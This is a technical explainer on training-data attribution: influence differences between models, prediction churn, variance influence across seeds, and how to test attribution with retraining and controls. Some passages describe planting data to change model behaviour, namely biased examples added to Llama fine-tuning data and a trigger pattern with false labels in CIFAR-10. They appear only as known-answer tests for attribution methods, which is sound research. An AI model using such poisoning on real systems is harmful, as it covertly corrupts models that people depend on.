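An experiment that reduces influence differences and then measures churn would be stronger evidence. Roth and Liebig tried this with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". They wanted to add the graph Influence Difference between student and teacher to the training loss, but this would require computing far too many gradients at every step, so they used a two-stage substitute called DropDistillation.

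1. At each step, delete every edge of the graph with a probability of 20%, give the same damaged graph to both networks, and train the student to match the teacher's logits.
2. Once this stops helping, continue with ordinary distillation on the full graph.

Deleting an edge removes a neighbour's direct contribution, so a student that matches the teacher on many graphs with deleted edges should learn how much each neighbour matters to the teacher. Roth and Liebig support this with a Taylor expansion. If the deletions leave the average strength of each edge unchanged, the expected squared error is approximately the error on the full graph plus a penalty on differences between the student's and teacher's gradients with respect to the edges. The graph Influence Difference instead uses gradients with respect to the neighbours' features.

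Predictions can be stable even when the influence difference is large. In the first case of the example above, both neighbours provide the same evidence, +1. If either edge is dropped and the remaining weight rises to 1 to compensate, both networks still output 1. DropDistillation would therefore have nothing to correct, even though the graph Influence Difference is 160%.

The table compares DropDistillation with ordinary distillation, each used alone and with DropEdge, an existing technique that deletes random edges while the student trains. Churn compares each student's predictions with its teacher's. The students are attention networks with roughly 30 to 300 times fewer parameters than their teachers.

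| Dataset | Churn, ordinary distillation | Churn, with DropEdge | Churn, DropDistillation | Accuracy, with DropEdge | Accuracy, DropDistillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 32.1% | 21.6% | 19.1% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 9.0% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| WikiCS | 9.3% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| Photo | 22.9% | 19.2% | 15.1% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Citeseer | 30.9% | 24.6% | 20.5% | 62.9% | 66.3% |
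| PPI (F1 score for accuracy) | 9.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 79.0% | 85.0% |

DropDistillation had the lowest churn and the highest accuracy on all six datasets, including when Roth and Liebig compared it with a third distillation method. But on the four datasets where DropDistillation reduced churn most, DropEdge alone, which is not designed to match the teacher's influences, achieved about half to four fifths of the reduction. On Computers, for instance, it accounted for 10.5 of the 13 percentage points.

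The rest of the gain has other possible explanations. Each damaged graph in effect gives the student new examples labeled with the teacher's outputs, which may help the student even if its influences don't become more like the teacher's. The students also became more accurate, and a more accurate student will usually agree more often with an accurate teacher. Roth and Liebig do not report the graph Influence Difference between student and teacher after training, so it is unclear whether the method reduced it.

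Results were mixed when the student was a convolutional network. On Photo, DropDistillation lowered churn to 22.4%, compared with 40.6% for the best alternative. On Physics it raised churn to 15.1%, compared with 10.8% for a student trained without a teacher, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.0%. Roth and Liebig suggest that matching influences may not be the best aim when student and teacher can represent different functions.

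### Which lessons apply to training points?

Five of the six datasets each consist of a single graph, so a query's neighbour may also be one of the labelled nodes used in training. Such a neighbour affects the prediction through its features when the network classifies the query and through its label during training. The graph Influence Difference measures only the first effect, and a training-point influence difference is meant to measure the second. Changing an edge can have both kinds of effect. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* estimates the result without retraining, using a version of the proximal Bregman response function.

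Here too, the analysis needs to include queries on which the models agree. Suppose two models disagree about a scan, and 20 training points have large influence differences for it. If the same models have equally large influence differences for scans they label identically, the size of the differences does not explain the disagreement. The direction of the differences might explain it, but a summary based on absolute values discards direction, as the graph metric does.

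The near-zero correlation may not carry over to influence scores, because redundancy affects them differently from weights. In the example with two neighbours, the weights are the same whether the evidence agrees or conflicts. But removing one of several near-copies of a training point changes little, so predictions with plenty of redundant support in the training data might have small influence scores in both models, and therefore small influence differences. Unstable predictions could then show larger differences than stable ones.

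Measuring influence on probabilities could also create such a pattern artificially. This multiplies each score by p(1 − p), so the same effect on the log-odds looks about 25 times as large when p is 50% as when it is 99%. Unstable predictions are often near-ties, so they could show larger differences for that reason alone.

Input gradients and training-point scores also differ in estimation error. Software can compute a trained network's input gradients almost exactly, without an inverse Hessian or retraining, so if the gradients differ between two seeds, the networks respond differently to small changes in the input. A difference between two estimated training-point scores may instead come from an error in either estimate. Score differences could therefore correlate with stability simply because the estimates are less accurate for unstable predictions.

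## Which training points make a prediction vary from run to run?

A training procedure can produce many different models from the same dataset, and each run draws one of them. How much a prediction varies depends on this whole range of models, and two runs that disagree are only a small sample of it. Influence scores averaged over many seeds cannot explain the disagreement, because both runs have the same expected output. To explain it, we need to know which training points affect the spread of the outputs.

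Mlodozeniec and colleagues address this by treating training as sampling. Suppose we train many models on the full dataset with different seeds and record their outputs on one query, then do the same without the training point z. Distributional training data attribution is the task of predicting how the second set of outputs differs from the first. Let X be the output of a random run on the full dataset and Y the output of a random run without z. They define three measures of the difference:

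- The mean influence of z is E(X) − E(Y).
- The variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X). It is positive if removing z makes the outputs more spread out.
- The Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions. For two equally long lists of outputs, we can compute it by sorting both lists, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the differences. It responds to any change in the mean, the spread or the shape.

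In the example below, a procedure has four equally likely outcomes, and each row after the first shows the same four runs with one training point removed.

| Point removed | Outputs of the four runs | Mean | Variance | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | – |
| z₁ | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| z₂ | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| z₃ | 5, 3, 7, 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

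Removing z₁ moves every output but leaves the runs as far apart as before. Removing z₂ brings the runs much closer together but does not change the mean, so an average of influence scores would miss it.

### From variance to disagreement

Variance influence measures expected disagreement directly. Suppose two models of the same procedure have independent seeds and outputs X and X′, both with mean m. Their prediction gap is (X − m) − (X′ − m). Squaring it and taking the average gives

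E[(X − X′)²] = Var(X) + Var(X′) − 2·Cov(X, X′) = 2·Var(X),

because independent outputs have zero covariance. Removing z therefore changes the expected squared gap by exactly twice the variance influence of z. In the example, removing z₂ lowers it from 10 to 2.5.

This result also gives influence differences a use for runs of the same procedure. When z gains weight in both models, the squared gap D² changes at the rate 2·D·ΔI, where ΔI is the influence difference. Averaged over all pairs of runs, ΔI on its own is zero, but the product is

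E[2·D·ΔI] = 4·Cov(f, I),

the covariance across runs between the output f and the influence score I. A training point thus increases disagreement if its score tends to be higher in the runs whose output is already high. This assumes that each run's output changes smoothly with the weight of z.

For two different procedures A and B, the expected squared gap has three parts:

E[(f_A − f_B)²] = (m_A − m_B)² + Var(f_A) + Var(f_B).

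A gives the earlier scan a probability of 70% on average, and B gives it 60%. If the standard deviation between runs is 15 percentage points for each, the expected squared gap between their predictions is 100 + 225 + 225 = 550. The seeds account for 450 of this, or 82%. Averaged influence differences concern only the other 100, which comes from the difference between the two averages.

Removing a training point can lower a prediction's variance but raise its churn, because churn also depends on how close the outputs are to the boundary between classes. If a margin is normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, two runs predict different classes about 12% of the time. If removing a training point lowers the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1, the variance falls by three quarters, but churn on that query rises to about 43%.

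### Estimating the change without retraining

Measuring these influences directly would require a new set of runs for every training point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid this by reusing one set:

1. Train several models on the full dataset with different seeds, and record each model's output on the query.
2. For each model, estimate how removing z would change that output, and add the estimated change.
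3. Compare the original outputs with the shifted ones, using the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance.

The estimate in the second step can come from an influence function, which gives −I(z, q)/n, or from differentiating through the training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate forwards. After every training step, they update the parameters' response to the removal. Memory use does not grow with the length of the run, but every training point (or group of points) needs its own response. MAGIC differentiates backwards, so it needs a separate pass for every query.

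Checking a predicted change in variance takes many runs. If the outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%. Comparing 50 runs with z and 50 without it can therefore reliably detect only changes of more than half the variance. Detecting a change of 1% would take about 160,000 runs of each kind. The shifted outputs avoid much of this noise because each one comes from the same run as its original, but their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimated shifts.

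### What the experiments found

Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted many networks to a small synthetic dataset for one-dimensional regression and compared their outputs at one query. Removing training point x₃₀ shifted the mean output most. Removing x₃₁ shifted the mean only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run, so x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence, which measures the change in the whole distribution of outputs. Without x₃₁, the remaining data probably constrained the fitted curves less near the query.

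The pattern also appeared on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers used influence functions to look for training images whose removal would change the variance of an output a lot but its mean only a little. Retraining without those images confirmed the predicted effect. An earlier version of the paper suggests removing such examples to make a model's behaviour more repeatable.

A third experiment tested whether the method could predict a whole distribution. The experiment used 50 small networks trained on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete, and removed a random 10% of the training data. Differentiating through training gave shifted outputs that were closer to the outputs of retrained networks than the original outputs were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

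Groups of data also ranked differently by mean influence than by variance influence. For both UCI Concrete and MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues made 20 copies of the training set, each missing a random tenth of the data, and trained 50 networks on each copy. They ranked the 20 removals by each kind of influence. The table compares these rankings with the ranking by the absolute change in the mean. The distance is the total number of places the items in one ranking must move to match the other. It can be at most 200 and averages 133 for unrelated rankings.

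| Compared with mean influence | Overlap of the top 10% | Distance between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, UCI Concrete | 47% | 27.4 |
| Wasserstein, MNIST | 54% | 32.2 |
| Variance, UCI Concrete | 8% | 129.7 |
| Variance, MNIST | 11% | 106.3 |

The rankings by mean and variance overlap about as much as expected by chance, though noise may explain much of this. With 50 runs per dataset, removing a random tenth of the data may well change the variance by less than the error in measuring it.

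In the same experiments, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that only one of the methods they compared, differentiating through training, captured the changes in variance. Influence functions did not, even with the full Hessian. A point's influence on variance depends on how its score varies with the output from run to run, so an accurate average score is not enough to estimate it. This is consistent with the MNIST result, since it may be easier to identify a few points with extreme effects than to rank 20 random removals.

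Approximate Hessians can also make predicted changes too large or too small, which rank correlations don't detect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the size without retraining. If the approximation were perfect, multiplying a training gradient by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse would return the same gradient, so they choose the scaling factor that brings the result closest to the original gradient over the training data. The correction improved measured accuracy only slightly, but the predicted distributions looked unreasonable without it. It might also help put two models' scores on the same scale before subtracting them, but this is untested.

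### Why influence functions can work without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long training run gives nearly the same answer as an influence function, even if the loss has many minima. Let r be the parameters' response to removing z, scaled so that the removal moves them by r/n. On average, a training step with learning rate η changes r by

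η · [∇L(z, θ) − H·r].

The first term moves the parameters away from fitting z, and the second pulls them back according to the curvature of the loss. The two terms balance when r = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the influence function's estimate. This balance requires the run to settle at a minimum, but not at the only one. The main conditions are as follows:

- The loss is smooth, and the parameters and the response stay within bounds.
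- The learning rate shrinks slowly enough for training to keep making progress, but fast enough to average out the noise from random batches.
- The run settles at a local minimum and approaches it quickly enough. At a saddle point, the response would grow without limit.
- The minimum may have completely flat directions, but the gradient of z has no component along them. In all other directions, the curvature stays above a fixed positive value.

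The response then converges to the influence function's value, possibly plus a component along the flat directions that depends on the run's history. In a small network trained on UCI Concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had almost no effect on the outputs. The correlation was higher with smaller learning rates.

The theorem shows that two estimates agree, but not that either predicts the result of retraining. Suppose half of all runs end in a valley of the loss where the output is 0, and half in a valley where it is 1. Removing z leaves both valleys in place, but 80% of runs now end in the second. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Yet every influence score is zero, because the procedure only moves each run within its own valley.

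Another theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues compares the distributions directly, but it excludes this kind of case. It treats trained parameters as random draws, almost always from the global minima of the loss. The theorem shows that, among small, smooth shifts of the parameters, the one given by influence functions comes closest to turning the distribution from training with z into the distribution from training without it. The proof assumes that the loss on z is the same at every global minimum, so removing z cannot make one minimum better than another.

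Predicting the distribution of outputs across runs is easier than predicting the output of a particular run. If removing z sends individual runs to different valleys but leaves the share of runs in each valley unchanged, the predicted outputs can have the right distribution even when they are wrong for individual runs. An experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues on removing harmful data fits this view. They trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove. They chose either a separate set for each model, based on that model's scores, or one set for all ten, based on the average scores. Both methods improved test accuracy, but the shared set improved it more on average. If each model's scores had accurately described its own run, the separate sets should have done at least as well. However, averaging over ten models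 also reduces estimation error, which could explain the result on its own.

### Are leave-one-out effects only noisy?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence scores have low correlations with leave-one-out effects because the effects are real but tiny compared with the variation between runs, whereas some researchers have concluded that the scores are wrong. Mlodozeniec's team removed four training points from UCI Concrete, one at a time, and trained 500 networks with different seeds for each removal. For individual networks, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero. When the outputs were averaged over seeds, the correlation rose towards 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds.

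Noise alone could produce both results. Vary and colleagues show that averaging over R retraining seeds gives a measured correlation of

(true correlation) / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real effects. If the true correlation were 1 and λ were 117, single runs would give about 0.09 and averages of 500 runs would give 0.90.

But the evidence is limited, since the experiment used one query and four removed points. Four unrelated pairs of averages would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about once in 20 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation with averages of ten runs, but that does not settle the question either, because at the noise level above, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.28 with those averages.

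### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues define the influence of a set of training points by how easily we could tell whether a model's training data included them. Given one output, we have to decide whether it came from a model trained on the full dataset or from one trained without those points. We make a false alarm if we decide that the points were missing when they were present, and a miss if we fail to detect that they were missing. A stricter threshold for deciding that they were missing reduces false alarms but increases misses. The curve of the lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate describes how far apart the two output distributions are.

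The curves of two training points can cross, and then neither point is more influential in every respect. This happens when one point has a small effect in every run and another has a large effect in a few runs. Panda and colleagues avoid this problem with a result similar to the central limit theorem. Training consists of many small steps, and as the number of steps grows, the curve approaches the one for two bell curves with the same spread. The influence score is the distance μ between their centres, measured in standard deviations. At a 5% false alarm rate, we would notice the missing points 26% of the time when μ is 1 and 91% of the time when μ is 3.

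Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm uses a single training run. At many stages of the run, it measures how similar the query's gradient is to the average gradient of each of two random batches, one that includes the points of interest and one that leaves them out. It subtracts an auxiliary model's signal to reduce the correlation between successive measurements. It then treats the two lists of similarities as samples from the two distributions, computes μ at many thresholds and keeps the value with the largest magnitude.

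Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 biased examples about either Joe Biden or abortion to an instruction dataset, which made the fine-tuned model answer more negatively about that subject. They compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities over the run. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of an example's score, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was 64% lower on average with f-INE than with LESS. The top-scoring fifth of the data contained more than 60% of the biased examples about Biden with f-INE and 44% with LESS. One subtly biased example scored 2.64 with f-INE but 0.04 with LESS, because the two lists of similarities had nearly the same mean but one had a long tail.

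The 64% figure probably overstates the gain in stability. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes any score near zero look unstable. Scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 have a ratio of 2, but adding 1 to each lowers the ratio to 0.02 without changing how much they vary. f-INE keeps the most extreme value over all thresholds, which tends to push scores away from zero. Its better detection of biased examples is stronger evidence in its favour, because detection does not depend on the scale of the scores.

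f-INE has two further problems as a way to explain disagreement between runs. First, its samples come from different stages of one run, and the model trains on the points of interest throughout, so the samples do not show how retrained models would vary. Second, μ does not separate a change in spread from a change in mean. If two distributions have the same centre but one is twice as wide, μ is +1 at a threshold two standard deviations (of the narrower one) above the centre and −1 at the same distance below, so the sign of the final score is arbitrary.

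### Why variance influence cannot explain one pair

Variance influence describes the average over all pairs of runs, but a particular pair can behave differently. In the example with four runs, removing z₃ lowers the variance from 5 to 2, but the gap between the second and third runs widens from 2 to 4. Someone explaining why those two models disagree would draw the wrong conclusion from the variance influence of z₃.

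Explaining that pair requires the two models' own scores, which is the task that Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution.

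## How can an explanation based on influence differences be tested?

An influence difference predicts how the gap between two models' predictions would change if both were retrained without a given training point, so retraining can test it. No published study appears to have done this, so the design below adapts tests that researchers use on single models.

If the explanation is about two training procedures, A and B, the test should use many new seeds and measure the change in the average gap. If A and B are two particular models, the test has to keep their original seeds, which requires a different design (described below).

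### The retraining test

For two procedures, the test has five steps.

1. Fix the query and the output function, such as the margin between the two classes that A and B predict.
2. Train several models with each procedure, average each procedure's influence scores, and subtract B's averages from A's.
3. Choose the points to remove. If A has the higher output, the points with the largest positive influence differences should narrow the gap. Add up their influence differences, divide by −n, and record the result as the predicted shift.
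4. With new seeds, train models of both procedures on the full dataset and on the dataset without the chosen points.
5. Subtract the average gap on the full dataset from the average gap on the reduced one, and compare the result with the predicted shift.

The test needs new models trained on the full dataset, even though the models from the second step already exist. People usually pick a query because two models disagree about it, so the gap in those runs may be unusually large. Suppose the gap was 3 logits in the runs that drew attention to the query, but the average over all seeds is 1. New models trained without the chosen points would then have a gap of about 1 even if the removal did nothing, and the gap would seem to have shrunk by two thirds. Choosing points and testing them on the same runs causes a similar error, because the largest influence differences are partly noise from those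 runs.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that introduced SOURCE, describes a similar test for one model. The test uses 100 test points that models from five seeds all classify correctly. For each one, it removes the most helpful training points, retrains with three seeds, and checks whether the prediction is wrong on average. If not, it repeats this with a larger set. Each extra attempt makes it more likely that noise alone will flip the prediction, so the results need to be compared with random removals of the same sizes.

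### Controls

A shift in the predicted direction is weak evidence by itself, since removing other points might have caused the same shift. Each control below removes the same number of points as the main test.

| Points removed | Expected shift in the gap | What a large shift would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | Almost none | The gap depends on the amount of data |
| Points of the same classes, with similar losses in both models but small influence differences | Little | Class balance or badly fitted points moved the gap |
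| Points with large, nearly equal scores in both models | Little, although both outputs move | Any influential points would have worked |
| Points chosen by comparing two runs of A, tested on new pairs of A runs | None on average | The test produces false positives |

Removing data also shortens training if the number of passes over the data stays the same. In their work on bad advice, Paulo and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the number of steps, and it made almost no difference. Ranking the examples by loss or by length did not predict the results of retraining well.

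The class control matters because some methods favour training points from the query's own class, so Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, allowed every method to remove only points of that class. In another experiment, they used several methods to pick small training sets from CIFAR-10. Models trained on the sets picked by influence functions and TRAK were less accurate than models trained on random sets, but much of the gap disappeared when they required equal numbers of points from each class.

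### How many models the test needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the gap across pairs of runs, and δ the shift that we expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

retrained pairs. If σ is 1 logit and δ is 0.2, this comes to 392 pairs, or 784 models. The full dataset, the main removal and the first three controls make five conditions, so the test would take 3,920 models for a single query. Panda and colleagues likewise put the cost of a direct test for one model at hundreds of retrainings with the points and hundreds without them.

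The number of model pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected shift, so the easiest way to reduce it is to remove a group of points. If removing a group shifts the gap by 0.8 instead of 0.2, about 25 pairs per condition are enough. However, sums of influence scores tend to become less accurate as groups grow, so removing a large group may not produce the predicted shift even if its members were well chosen.

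We can also compare a weight of zero with a double weight, instead of comparing the full dataset with one that lacks the points. If the effect is linear, this doubles the shift and cuts the number of pairs needed to a quarter. It also better matches an influence difference, which measures the slope of the gap at the original weight. However, it could hide a difference between the effects of removing points and raising their weight. A linear estimate requires these effects to have opposite signs, but in the experiments by Li and colleagues they often did not.

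A third way to reduce the number of pairs is to use the same seeds with and without the points. If the two gaps for a given seed have a positive correlation ρ, their difference varies less and the number of pairs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The table gives the approximate number of pairs per condition when σ is 1 logit.

| Expected shift | Separate seeds | Matched seeds, ρ = 0.5 | Matched seeds, ρ = 0.9 |
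|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 196 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 49 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 12 | 2 |

(The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because a few pairs cannot give a reliable estimate of the standard deviation.)

Matching works only if a seed still leads to a similar model after the removal. Deleting points from the dataset would move the others into different batches, so it is better to keep the points and give them zero weight, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. Even that may not be enough for a network trained from scratch, because tiny changes early in training can make runs diverge. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied between tasks. They also found that in some cases more pretraining made language models less stable. A pilot with about 20 seeds would give a rough estimate of ρ before the full test.

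### Testing an explanation of one pair

For two particular models, we can retrain each one on the changed data with its original seed, using hardware and software that repeat a run exactly. The result has no random error, but we still need to compare it with the effects of other small changes to the data, because any small change might make these runs produce different models.

One test compares removing the chosen points with removing random ones. Both models are retrained once without the chosen points and 99 times without random sets of the same size, which requires training 200 models. If the chosen points were no different from random ones, they would have only a 1% chance of producing the largest shift in the predicted direction. The random sets can also be matched to the chosen points on class and loss, so that the test controls for both. The result applies only to the two training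 runs being compared.

### Scoring the whole list

Removing the top-ranked points tests only one end of the list. To test the rest, Paulo and colleagues sorted their examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a model on each group alone. Misalignment mostly rose with influence, from about 20 percentage points below the result for random examples to about 20 above it. To test an explanation of the gap between two models' predictions, we could remove each tenth of the ranked list in turn. The resulting change in the gap should shift gradually from one sign to the other across the list.

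The linear datamodeling score also tests the full list. Park and colleagues define it for one model. They take random subsets of the training data and add up the influence scores of the points in each. They then train models on each subset and average their outputs on the query. The score is the rank correlation between the sums and the average outputs, and researchers usually average it over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of the data, with five models per subset and 2,000 queries.

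Scoring an explanation of the gap between A and B requires training models with both procedures on every subset. Influence differences, instead of influence scores, are summed for each subset, and the sums are compared with A's average output minus B's. With as many subsets and models per subset as Park and colleagues used, this takes 1,000 models. The same models can be reused for every query, whereas the removal test needs new models for each one.

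A good score for each model does not ensure a good score for the gap. In this example, the scores for A are exactly right and the scores for B are four times too small.

| Subset | A, actual | A, predicted | B, actual | B, predicted | Gap, actual | Gap, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

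Both models have a perfect score of 1, but the score for the gap is −1, the worst possible. A good score for the gap also doesn't show that the subtraction helped. If B's output hardly changes between subsets, A's influence scores alone will predict the gap well, so they should serve as a baseline.

Seed noise lowers the score for a gap more than the score for a single model. Vary and colleagues' formula from the previous section divides the true correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance. Suppose that A and B have equal variances and that their average outputs correlate at c across subsets. Subtracting their outputs removes the variation they share but combines their seed noise, so λ for the gap becomes λ/(1 − c). The table gives the correlation that perfect predictions would reach at each of the three values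 of λ that Vary and colleagues measured, assuming c = 0.9 and five seeds per subset.

| Task | λ, one model | Best possible, one model | Best possible, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| QNLI, fine-tuned language model | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned language model | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Excellent influence differences could therefore still score only 0.3 for a gap on CIFAR-10. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from the spread between seeds and subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs. On CIFAR-10, this worked better with two seeds per subset than plain averaging did with 20. Gaps would need more seeds. As a safeguard, the method keeps the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. In the CIFAR-10 row, the true share for the gap is only about 13%, so the correction would be incomplete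 unless R was at least 12.

The score also assumes that the effects of training points add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that data can combine in different ways and still produce the same individual scores. Suppose four groups of training data form two pairs, and a gap appears only if a subset contains one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups have the same score, so the predicted gap is the same for every subset of two groups, even though only four of the six such subsets have a gap.

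### Finding sets that flip a prediction

A stricter test is to find a set of training points whose removal changes the predicted class. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for such sets in five binary text-classification tasks, using logistic regression on word counts or on features from the language model BERT. A simple search ranks training points by their estimated influence on the predicted probability and adds them to the set until their estimated combined effect is large enough to change the predicted class. An iterative search then updates the model as if those points had been removed, recomputes the influence estimates, and looks for a smaller set within the first one.

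Both searches found a set for the same share of test examples. The "flipped" columns give the share of all test examples whose prediction changed after retraining without the set.

| Task and features | Set found | Flipped, simple | Average size, simple | Flipped, repeated | Average size, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 78% | 78% | 247 | 78% | 151 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 79% | 76% | 484 | 72% | 303 |
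| Essay grades, words | 12% | 12% | 352 | 11% | 134 |
| Essay grades, BERT | 9% | 9% | 484 | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions, words | 91% | 91% | 500 | 91% | 345 |
| Emotions, BERT | 83% | 78% | 524 | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech, words | 67% | 65% | 808 | 60% | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 49% | 546 | 44% | 239 |
| Tweets, words | 99% | 98% | 345 | 91% | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 73% | 858 | 68% | 569 |

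When the simple search found a set, the predicted flip happened in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and features. The range for the repeated search was 76% to 100%, so its smaller sets were somewhat less reliable. Some sets were tiny. For example, one model wrongly labelled a film review as negative, and removing a single negative training review that also mentioned sex and drugs reversed the prediction.

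These models are convex, the easiest case for influence functions. *Datamodels* (2022) reports a similar experiment with neural networks on 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the experiment removed 10, 20, 40 or more of the training images with the largest datamodel weights, retrained several networks each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. It then enlarged the estimated removal set by 20% to be safe. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of the enlarged sets. About half of the test images required removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images, and a fifth required removing fewer than 40.

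For two models that disagree, the equivalent is a small set of training points whose removal makes them predict the same class. But if removing 250 images can often change one model's prediction, a set chosen from A's scores alone might end the disagreement by changing A's prediction to B's. To justify subtracting one model's scores from the other's, a set chosen by influence difference should end the disagreement with fewer points than sets chosen from either model's scores alone. The test results should include both models' outputs, since the removal can also make the models agree by making both wrong.

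### What passing the test would establish

If the chosen points shift the gap as predicted and the controls do not, we can expect changing the weight of those points to change the gap. That may be enough to decide which labels to check or which data to collect. Other sets of points may also change the gap, however. Yang and colleagues note that several different sets might each flip the same prediction, and that the set can depend on the random seed. A failed test also does not prove that a point played no part, because a near-duplicate may have taken its place.

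Passing a removal test would not establish how the gap arose. In the three-point example, removing P3 closes the gap, although P3 was in both training sets. Tailor and colleagues similarly point out that a removal test on a single model does not show whether the chosen points are the ones that drive the prediction. They therefore added a second test with a known answer. They put a small pattern in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. For each query, 50 of the planted images were relevant.

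TRAK had been close to the best method in the removal test on CIFAR-10, but its 50 top-ranked images included only 0.9% of the relevant ones, no better than chance. Influence functions with EK-FAC found 5.8%, while comparing the network's final features found 98.5%. This is probably because the network had learned the planted images almost perfectly, so their loss gradients were tiny.

A comparison of two procedures could use the same idea. If B covers the corner of every image, both in training and in use, only A can learn the pattern. On a query with the pattern, the planted images should have some of the largest influence differences, and removing them should close most of the gap in predictions. But the gap would also close if B stopped covering the corner, and we can't learn that from scores for training points.
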